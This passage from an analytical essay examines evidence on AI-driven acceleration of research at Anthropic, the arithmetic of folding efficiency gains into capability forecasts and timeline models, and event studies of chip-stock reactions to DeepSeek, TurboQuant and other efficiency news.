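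Cotra notes that 10x is close to the 12x that employees reported. The match is suggestive but weak, because the 12x comes from casual polls and she says that substantially more or less than 10x is plausible.

The estimates of 3.5x and 10x conflict less than they seem to, because they are for doubling different quantities. Tadepalli's 3.5x is the increase in labour needed to double the rate at which research produces results, and *Because 8 ≈ e²* offers a guess of about the same increase for doubling overall R&D output. Cotra's 10x is for doubling the growth of effective compute, including the part that comes from larger training runs. Growth in effective compute is the right quantity for interpreting AECI, because larger training runs also raise AECI scores.

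### Tadepalli's objection to the 80% figure

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but laboratories also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that growth in this research compute explains enough of the acceleration to bring AI's contribution to it below half.

Under his formula, if the rate of progress has doubled, research compute explains half of the increase, measured in logarithms, once it is 2.2 times as large, because 2.2^0.45 is about the square root of 2. Labour then has to be only 1.9 times as large, compared with 3.5 times if research compute stays the same.

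Research compute could easily have more than doubled in a year at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, so the objection is serious. But research compute was also growing before October 2025, and Cotra holds that this growth, along with hiring, was needed to keep progress steady as research got harder. If so, only growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration.

Suppose research compute has been tripling each year and continues to do so. Under Tadepalli's formula as stated, the latest tripling speeds up progress by a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.64. Cotra would attribute no speedup to it, because the old rate of progress already required compute to triple each year. If research compute instead went from tripling to growing sixfold each year, both would accept that some of the acceleration came from chips.

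Cotra's argument seems stronger in principle, since a model that ignored ideas becoming harder to find would have predicted strong acceleration throughout the years when laboratories were expanding quickly. Tadepalli could still be right about the share, because Anthropic may have increased its research compute faster than before. The published findings do not settle the question, and METR's 80% is a guess whose supporting evidence Anthropic redacted.

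### Whether the acceleration will compound

More broadly, Cotra claims that AI progress could now accelerate very rapidly, because better models speed up research, which then produces better models sooner. If this continues to compound, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year.

The extrapolation holds only if AI labour grows fast enough to overcome both the difficulty of finding ideas and the shortage of research compute. By Tadepalli's formula, making research four times as fast as it was without AI would take 12 times as much labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, research on the same chips could never go more than 2.2 times as fast as it did without AI, so no amount of labour would be enough. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence against such a low limit, but a limit that begins to bind at twice the old pace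 might be hard to detect in a company that has only just reached that pace.

The faster trend is also only about a year old, and METR thinks causes other than AI had a large role at its start. Even if AI now contributes most of the acceleration, researchers have only a few months of data on how its contribution grows. That is too little to distinguish a one-time rise in the rate from the start of an explosion.

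Evidence from OpenAI suggests slower change. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that newer models have made little progress on real research tasks drawn from OpenAI's own work. If so, AI may be getting much better at carrying out well-specified work without getting much better at deciding what is worth trying. McCandlish similarly summarises METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. However, Naam wrote before METR published, and one company's tasks may miss the kind of help that now matters most.

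Revenue growth is a poor way to judge whether research returns are diminishing. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company grows any faster.

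According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. Forecasters who shared those expectations should revise them upwards. A reasonable central assumption is that Anthropic's models will keep improving at 1.4 to 2 times the earlier rate for the next year, with less acceleration across the industry. Compounding growth is a real possibility, but one company's benchmark trend is not enough evidence for it.

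Anthropic could resolve part of the disagreement. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks". The most useful figure it could include is how fast its research compute grew before and after October 2025, because readers could then judge how much of the acceleration might be due to AI rather than to more compute.

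## Checking whether a forecast already counts the gains

A line through past capability scores already includes engineering gains, because better kernels, architectures and data helped produce those scores. Anyone who extends the line assumes that such gains will keep arriving at about the usual rate. Adding the gain from a new kernel or architecture on top of the line would count it twice, so the forecast should change only if that gain is larger than engineers usually achieve in the same time.

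Before GPT-5, the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 17 points a year. At that rate it would have gone from 150 to about 168 over the next 13 months, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166. In that time specialists released FlashAttention-4 and contestants kept breaking the NanoGPT speedrun record, yet the best score still finished slightly below the earlier trend. A forecaster who had raised the trend forecast for each piece of efficiency news would have been further off than one who left it alone.

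The line has to be fitted only to data from before the news. Including Astra's score in the fit would pull the line toward that score and make any surprise look smaller.

### Converting a gain into time

If software improves r-fold a year, a compute-equivalent gain of g equals ln(g) ÷ ln(r) years of software progress. A gain of 2 equals 7.6 months of progress if software improves threefold a year, and 3.6 months if it improves tenfold.

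Milestones move by less than this, because effective compute also grows as developers buy more chips. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and software improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. A twofold gain then brings every later milestone forward by ln 2 ÷ ln 12.6 years, or 3.3 months. The table gives both conversions.

| Gain | Software progress, r = 3 | Software progress, r = 10 | Milestones arrive earlier by, r = 3 | Milestones arrive earlier by, r = 10 |
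|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% saving | 3.3 days | 1.6 days | 1.4 days | 1.0 day |
| 2x | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.2 months |
| 2.5x | 10 months | 4.8 months | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |

The first row corresponds to AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini, and the last row corresponds to using perfect kernels in a run that now has 40% utilisation. Kernel gains belong on the compute side of a forecast, but the arithmetic is the same.

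The conversion assumes that the gain holds at the scale of a leading model. At r = 3, a 2x gain equals 7.6 months of software progress, but if a 2x gain in small runs shrinks to 1.2x at that scale, it equals only two months.

The last two columns also assume that the gain adds to those from other changes. Suppose a laboratory usually makes its software three times as efficient in a year through a dozen changes. If a new architecture contributes a factor of 2 and the other changes only 1.5, the total is still 3 and the forecast should not change. If the other changes still contribute 3, the total is 6 and milestones arrive 3.3 months earlier. An occasional gain of 2 is no evidence that progress has sped up, because the historical record also includes large jumps. For example, the Chinchilla correction gave a gain of a factor of 3.7 for a run of about 10^22 FLOP.

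A one-time extra gain shifts the line upwards without making it steeper. If effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's level is 2.7 years away, and an extra doubling shortens that to about 2.5 years. If the yearly software factor instead rises from 3 to 6, the milestone is 2.1 years away, and the time saved grows for later milestones.

We can use the same figures to estimate how much a gain should raise benchmark scores. If the index rises 15 points a year while effective compute grows 12.6-fold, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4 points. A 1% saving in compute would add 0.06 points, which is too little for any benchmark to detect.

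### Trend lines and component models

A component model forecasts training compute and software progress separately, then multiplies them to get effective compute. It also needs an estimate of how much effective compute a milestone requires. A trend line relates capability directly to the date, so it doesn't need these estimates.

In a component model, the forecast date depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, and training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. The milestone is 6.5 years away if software improves twofold a year, 5.5 years away at threefold and 3.7 years away at tenfold.

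Cotra's well-known "biological anchors" model estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with biological systems such as the brain, and its original median forecast was around 2050. Epoch AI's essay on software progress cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress.

Component models can count the same gain twice, for example by including recovered utilisation under both hardware and software. AI's help with research is a newer source of error. Suppose software efficiency triples in a year in which AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. Without AI, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 3^(1/1.5), or about 2.1. A forecaster who treats the tripling as the rate without AI and then applies the AI speed-up gets a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2. The AI adjustment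 should include only growth in AI's help beyond the level already in the data.

Component models can also leave gains out, such as those from post-training when the software rate comes from pre-training loss.

A trend line includes post-training automatically, but its forecast is wrong when one of the inputs changes. Suppose growth in training compute slows from 4.2-fold to twofold a year, while software still improves threefold. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year, so the index should rise at about 71% of its old pace, or 10.6 points a year instead of 15. If some of the software gains depended on scale and the software rate also drops to twofold, the index rises by about 8 points. The old trend line would be 4 to 7 points too high after one year.

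### Extending the capability index

Anyone who extends the index's past trend assumes that compute, algorithms, data and post-training will together keep contributing as much as before. The starting date chosen for that trend can affect the forecast more than any single innovation. Epoch AI has estimated that the best scores rose by about 8 points a year before a change in 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, the slower trend gives 159 after thirteen months and the faster one gives 166.

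Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, puts the faster pace at two to three times the old one. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he dates the change to the first reasoning models in September 2024, but says other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the slower and faster trends and were too low because the faster one continued.

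Todd also considered Mythos as a test case after Anthropic announced it. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model seemed to show six months of progress in two. Outsiders estimated that it was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's scale. Todd suggested that Anthropic's index might contain more coding tasks, but a commenter pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, with one set converted to the other scale. Mythos could therefore be ahead of Anthropic's earlier models and still be on trend for the industry.

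Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. If training compute also rose fivefold, that alone would equal 7.6 months of progress on a trend of 12.6-fold growth a year, more than enough to explain a four-month lead. But such a jump brings later progress forward without making the trend steeper. METR later found that training compute did not drive Anthropic's acceleration, which makes the compute explanation look weaker for the longer trend.

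### Extending METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Wiblin, it doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months afterwards. The faster rate is an eightfold increase each year. A forecast that extrapolates this trend needs no separate rate for software gains, because the doubling time already includes them.

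By July 2026, the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires about 3.4 doublings, which would take 14 months at the faster pace and two years at the slower one.

Wiblin gives three reasons for caution. The tasks are mostly well-specified programming work, which AI does best and which is only part of AI research. The people who set the human times were also new to the code, and someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace. Finally, a 50% success rate is too low to replace staff. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at that level always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, sometimes on another third and never on the rest.

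Performance also varies widely with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on tasks with easy-to-check results is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a gap of about four times, so he moved towards expecting faster progress. For randomly selected work inside AI companies, the time horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and the post reports no sign that this gap was growing quickly.

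Ramez Naam disagrees about the gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and argues that real research tasks are much messier than benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He has little comparable data from Anthropic.

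The disagreement affects forecast dates. If real work stays behind by a constant factor of three, it reaches each milestone about six months late at the faster pace. If the gap keeps widening, real work is improving more slowly and the delay grows. Four months of data from one company can't settle which is right, but they are a good reason not to treat a benchmark's doubling time as the doubling time for all research.

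### Why the recent pace might not last

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 update, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But it forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for similar reasons. In October 2025, he estimated that developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost a millionfold, which nobody can afford. On this view, a trend line from 2024 to 2026 includes gains from a cheap increase in compute that developers can't repeat.

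Ord's argument takes the cost of reinforcement learning as given, so engineering news could change this forecast more than it would change a trend line. But a single gain would have to be enormous to change it much. On a log scale, tripling the efficiency of reinforcement learning supplies only 8% of another millionfold increase (ln 3 ÷ ln 1,000,000).

The public index had shown neither of the expected slowdowns by September 2026, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the opposite. Ord's argument is mainly about what happens from 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

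### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP project collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) and the public. Respondents can reason however they like, so their forecasts don't all make the same assumption about software progress.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of the forecasts with the results. His own forecasts for the first two tests in the table were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low.

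| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

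Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters were more accurate about things that change more slowly. For example, most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd blames part of his error on assuming that equal percentage-point gains in a score are equally difficult. When capability grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects only another two points after 10% will keep mistaking ordinary progress for a breakthrough.

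The panel's record gives some reason to move its forecasts earlier. But that correction already includes the engineering gains the panel didn't expect, so a separate adjustment for recent innovations would count them twice.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines its users' answers into a single date for milestones such as the first general AI system. The combined date doesn't come with a stated rate of software progress that a reader could inspect or replace. Questions about general AI can go years without an outcome to score, so the record of forecasts on them is hard to judge. A reader can check when users last updated their answers. If a well-known gain is older than those updates, someone who adds it to the Metaculus date is overruling users who had the chance to consider it.

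### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's forecasting model estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires and calculates how automation speeds up research along the way. Its forecasts therefore already include software progress, including new architectures, and adding those gains separately would count them twice.

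The team has revised its dates several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

One reason was that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. Both changes reinterpreted the trend without adding a newly announced engineering gain.

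In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to rely more on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles. If uplift is 2 and this quantity doubles every six months, uplift reaches 3 after six months and 5 after a year. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

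The record of *AI 2027* is mixed but better than most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, not counting any speed-up from AI.

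The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team itself estimated that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue was 80% of the predicted level and has since exceeded the prediction.

### Who changed their dates after METR's report

METR's November report changed the AI Futures Project's dates far more than the earlier evidence had. The new forecasts are for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

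They calculate from METR's figures that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The speed-up was therefore well above their baseline.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
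|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

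The agreement between these methods confirms less than it seems to, because they rely heavily on the same year of evidence from Anthropic. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes further automation, whereas the research-taste method extends the recent pace without further acceleration. The model's date became later when the team also required simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

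If a forecasting model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model is wrong or the measurement is too high. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a result if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it were lower. Starting from 4%, the probability of a true speed-up of at least 1.7 rises to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. The 80% and 10% figures are illustrative. The team also has good reason to doubt its old model, which it is now trying to correct. Still, the February date depends on METR's central estimate being about right, and METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3.

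Cotra also thinks the findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which the policy defines as AI roughly doubling the fastest earlier pace. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, now warns of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

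The same report moved Lifland's median by about three years but barely changed Mowshowitz's forecast, which already included most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He says forecasters should have made many of these revisions months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

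Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much" because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The magazine also finds that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are more likely to be years away than months.

### Working through an announcement

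Suppose a laboratory announces an architecture with a gain of 2, measured in training runs of 10^22 FLOP. A forecaster wants to know how much sooner AI will reach a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute.

1. **Name the baseline trend.** Here software improves threefold a year and training compute grows 4.2-fold, so the milestone is 2.7 years away. Better baselines may be coming. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-training improved over time and asked other developers to do the same, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Such a record would measure pre-training more directly than benchmark scores, although a forecaster would still have to separate the effect of larger training runs.

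2. **Test whether the news exceeds the trend.** A gain of 2 is 7.6 months of ordinary software progress. If laboratories find something similar most years, the forecast already includes it and the calculation can stop here. Suppose instead that about half of the gain, measured in logarithms, is beyond the usual flow. The surplus is then the square root of 2, or 1.41.

3. **Discount for transfer to scale.** The forecaster might see a 50% chance that the architecture keeps its full gain of 2 at the frontier, a 30% chance that the gain shrinks to 1.3 and a 20% chance that it disappears. The average logarithm of the gain is 61% of ln 2, so the surplus falls to 1.41^0.61, or about 1.24.

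4. **Adjust for slower compute growth.** If training compute grows threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold, effective compute grows ninefold. The milestone moves from 2.7 to 3.1 years away, a delay of five months, and the architecture recovers just over one of them. The forecast therefore moves about four months later even though the gain is real. Any scale-dependent part of the software rate would add to the delay.

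5. **Record what would change the estimate.** A surplus of 1.24 is worth only about 1.3 points on the capability index, so a single strong model can't confirm it. A test at 10^24 FLOP would be better evidence, and so would several releases in a row above the old line. The forecaster should also revisit the software rate when Anthropic publishes its promised analysis of its own pace.

Chip supply is one reason the fourth step matters. Wiblin says available computing power has been tripling each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20%. A government or a laboratory could also slow development deliberately, which trend lines do little to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in an essay Kokotajlo wrote about 2026 mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. A forecaster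 can give one date that assumes nobody intervenes and estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

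## Reading market reactions to efficiency news

Share prices also depend on forecasts, because investors pay for profits they expect a company to make. When chip shares fall because a laboratory has found a cheaper way to train or run models, the fall reflects only the part of the news that investors did not expect, and only its effect on chipmakers' profits, so its size is not a reliable measure of how much the innovation matters.

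Suppose a chipmaker's shares would be worth $90 if an efficiency gain arrives and $100 if it doesn't, and investors think the gain is 60% likely. The shares trade at 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 100, or $94. If the gain arrives, they fall to $90, a drop of 4.3%, although the gain makes the company worth 10% less than it would have been without it. If investors had been sure of the gain, the shares would already have traded at $90 and the announcement would not have moved them. So a small reaction can mean either that a gain is unimportant or that investors expected it.

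Chipmakers' share prices also depend on how much hardware customers will buy, what margins the chipmakers can earn, and interest rates. AI capability affects share prices only through these factors. An innovation that doubled what every laboratory could do with its chips would be a large capability gain, but could push Nvidia's shares up or down, depending on how many chips the laboratories then wanted.

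### The steps of an event study

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a price:

1. **Date the news.** Find when investors could first have acted on it, and choose a window of a day or more around that time.
2. **Estimate the normal return.** Usually this means fitting a line to the share's daily returns and the market's over the preceding months. The slope, called beta, shows how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%.
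3. **Subtract.** The abnormal return is the actual return minus beta times the market's return. (The line's intercept is tiny over a day.)
4. **Check for other news.** The calculation can't separate two announcements that fall in the same window.

For example, Nvidia's share price fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that was nearly as good as the best American models and far cheaper to use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares closing prices on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January. Nvidia fell 17.0% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. If we assume for illustration that Nvidia's beta was 2, its normal return was −3.0% and its abnormal return was −14.0%.

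*DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, puts Nvidia's loss for the day at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. The abnormal part would be 14/17 of that, or about $490 billion. Such figures should come from closing prices, because prices earlier in the day can differ. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), published at lunchtime in New York, reported the shares down a little over 15%.

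Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, also covers Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The table gives Nvidia's abnormal return for both episodes under different assumptions.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's actual return | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Abnormal return, S&P 500 with a beta of 1 | −15.5% | −3.1% |
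| Abnormal return, S&P 500 with a beta of 2 | −14.0% | −1.6% |
| Abnormal return, semiconductor index with a beta of 1 | −7.9% | +1.2% |

Adjusting for Nvidia's beta hardly changes the result for DeepSeek but halves it for Kimi K3. Using the semiconductor index as the benchmark changes the sign for Kimi K3, because Nvidia fell less than other chipmakers. For DeepSeek, that benchmark removes much of the effect, because the whole sector fell on the news. The S&P 500 is also affected by Nvidia, which made up roughly 7% of the index at the time of the DeepSeek news. Nvidia's own fall therefore accounts for more than one percentage point of the index's 1.5% drop. Without Nvidia, the market barely fell, and Nvidia's abnormal return is closer to −16%.

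Taboga makes no such adjustments and does not treat the raw returns as causal effects. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the July 2026 window also overlapped with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. But if Nvidia's abnormal returns had a daily standard deviation of 3%, a 14% abnormal fall would be nearly five standard deviations, and no other explanation for that Monday's fall is nearly as plausible as DeepSeek. The Kimi K3 figures are small enough to be noise.

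### What investors learned from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, so American investors had four trading days to react before the fall. The more important number was older still. In December 2024, DeepSeek had reported that training the base model underneath R1 cost $5.576 million in computing time. Taboga compares this with an estimate of $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, about 30 times as much. DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and later analyses raised doubts about its claims. (The often-quoted $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning comes from a later paper, so it can't have moved anyone in January.)

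*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) finds that machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately, while public attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. The shares may have fallen only on 27 January because investors were slow to understand a technical report, or because they learned from the app's popularity that ordinary users would accept a cheap substitute. An event study can't distinguish these explanations, and a forecaster who dates the news to 20 January and looks only at the next day's prices would miss the crash.

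Companies that sell computing hardware lost value, while companies that buy it in bulk lost little or gained. The semiconductor index fell 9.1%, but Microsoft lost only 2.1%, Amazon rose 0.2% and Meta rose 1.9%. Investors seem to have lowered their estimate of how much hardware AI needs without changing their view of AI itself.

Kimi K3 was near the frontier but, unlike R1, not especially cheap. R1 had cost users about 27 times less per token than OpenAI's o1-preview, whereas running a standard set of evaluations on K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. This time, the heaviest losses Taboga lists were at two rival Chinese laboratories, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). The S&P 500 fell 1.5% in both episodes, so the broad market alone would not have shown the difference.

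Nvidia's 14% fall is consistent with many different investor beliefs. Investors could have thought there was a 28% chance that long-run profits would halve, or a 56% chance that they would fall by a quarter. They might also have expected demand to hold up while cheaper rivals reduced Nvidia's margin.

Demand did not fall afterwards. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to Taboga. In hindsight, the sellers in January were too pessimistic, but this doesn't prove they were foolish, because a disaster with a 28% chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

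### TurboQuant and the memory makers

In March 2026, memory-chip shares fell for two days after Google promoted TurboQuant, which compresses the key-value cache, a model's store of attention keys and values for earlier tokens. The size of the cache is

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 covers one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 two-byte numbers per head stores 328 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 33 gigabytes.

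TurboQuant randomly rotates each vector to spread the information evenly across its numbers, then rounds each number to one of a few levels. Google claimed this reduces memory at least sixfold, which would leave under 3 bits per number when starting from 16.

The saving applies only to the cache. If the model in the example has 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes regardless of the cache's size. Serving one long conversation then needs 145 gigabytes instead of 173, a saving of 16%. With ten such conversations at once, the total falls from 468 gigabytes to 195, a saving of 58%. The headline factor of six becomes 1.2 for one conversation and 2.4 for ten, much as the gain from a faster kernel is limited by Amdahl's law.

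By Friday 27 March, shares in memory makers had diverged, Bloomberg reported. Flash memory makers such as Kioxia kept falling, but Samsung, which makes the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips, had recovered all of that day's losses, and its rival SK Hynix nearly all. Flash is slower and cheaper than high-bandwidth memory. Operators can use it for caches that don't fit in faster memory, for instance when a user leaves a long conversation and returns an hour later. Smaller caches leave less data to overflow into flash. Analysts at Morgan Stanley and Bloomberg Intelligence argued that demand for high-bandwidth memory would hold up, partly because the model's parameters still have to be stored there.

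This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because an active cache also occupies high-bandwidth memory, and TurboQuant saves space there too. Demand is sustained only if operators fill the freed space with more users or longer conversations, which is an assumption.

Flash makers suffered more for a simpler reason. Shares in Sandisk, another flash maker, had risen more than 1,000% since the end of August and Kioxia's more than 600%, so investors had large profits to take. They were also already nervous about inflation from the Iran war. The technical news was eleven months old, as Google's researchers had posted the TurboQuant paper in April 2025. Specialists could have priced it in earlier, so the fall is better evidence of when investors noticed the method than of its value.

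### OpenAI, Meta and the fall of 1 July 2026

In the third episode, two stories arrived together. On 30 June, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had more than halved the cost of running existing models (*OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*, 2026). The next day the semiconductor index fell 6.3%.

The evidence for the efficiency claim was weak. The Information relied on one unnamed person, who said engineers had applied new optimisations to ChatGPT for visitors without an account. At one point, a couple of hundred Nvidia GPUs were reportedly enough to serve them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many GPUs it took before, or which techniques the engineers used. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* adds that guests get very few features, so the gain might not carry over to the full product.

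Meanwhile, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning a cloud business to sell its spare computing power. *Wall Street ends choppy session lower as tech shares drop*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers Meta's plan and the 8.8% rise in its shares. It also mentions worries about high valuations and AI spending, but not OpenAI's efficiency gain. According to 券商中国's *凌晨美股突变，芯片全线暴跌，发生了什么？* (2026), a Chinese market report, the Meta story came out before American trading opened, and investors seem to have taken it as a sign of slower spending on hardware. Some analysts thought this was an overreaction, since a company that rents out spare chips can more easily afford new ones. Mark Zuckerberg had also raised the idea publicly in May.

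Individual share price moves give little support to the OpenAI explanation. *Meta出售算力造恐慌* (樊, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell only 1.25%, while the memory makers Micron and SanDisk fell more than 10% and Corning, which makes optical fibre, fell 13.6%. The S&P 500 fell 0.22%, so with a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −0.8%. If investors had concluded that OpenAI would need half as many Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia should have been among the biggest losers, as it was in January 2025.

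Asian trading could provide a better test. The Danish site NPinvestor, relaying Investing.com, says that Asian chip shares fell on "Wednesday" because of both reports. Wednesday was 1 July, and Asian exchanges had closed before the Meta story appeared. If Wednesday is correct, the Meta story can't explain the fall, though the OpenAI report might. If the site meant Thursday, Asian investors were also reacting to the American rout. Without intraday prices, we can't tell which report moved the shares.

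The chip index fell another 5.4% on 2 July, bringing the two-day loss to 11.4%. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) describes investors moving from chipmakers into software companies after the index gained more than 80% in half a year. Profit-taking is a better explanation than either report for why the shares that had risen most fell most. OpenAI's gain may have contributed, but a forecaster shouldn't attribute any particular portion of the fall to it.

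Several later sell-offs look similar on a chart, but they had other causes and belong in a different file:

- On 7 July the chip index fell 4.5%, which Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Slide on Worries Rally Has Run Too Far* put down to high valuations.
- In the week to 17 July it lost about 10%. A Reuters report on CNA cites profit-taking and borrowed money, along with Kimi K3 and a delay to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro.
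- On 28 July chip shares were down 6% by mid-morning as investors moved into more economically sensitive industries, according to Bloomberg's *Chipmakers Sink as Wall Street Rotation Powers On*.
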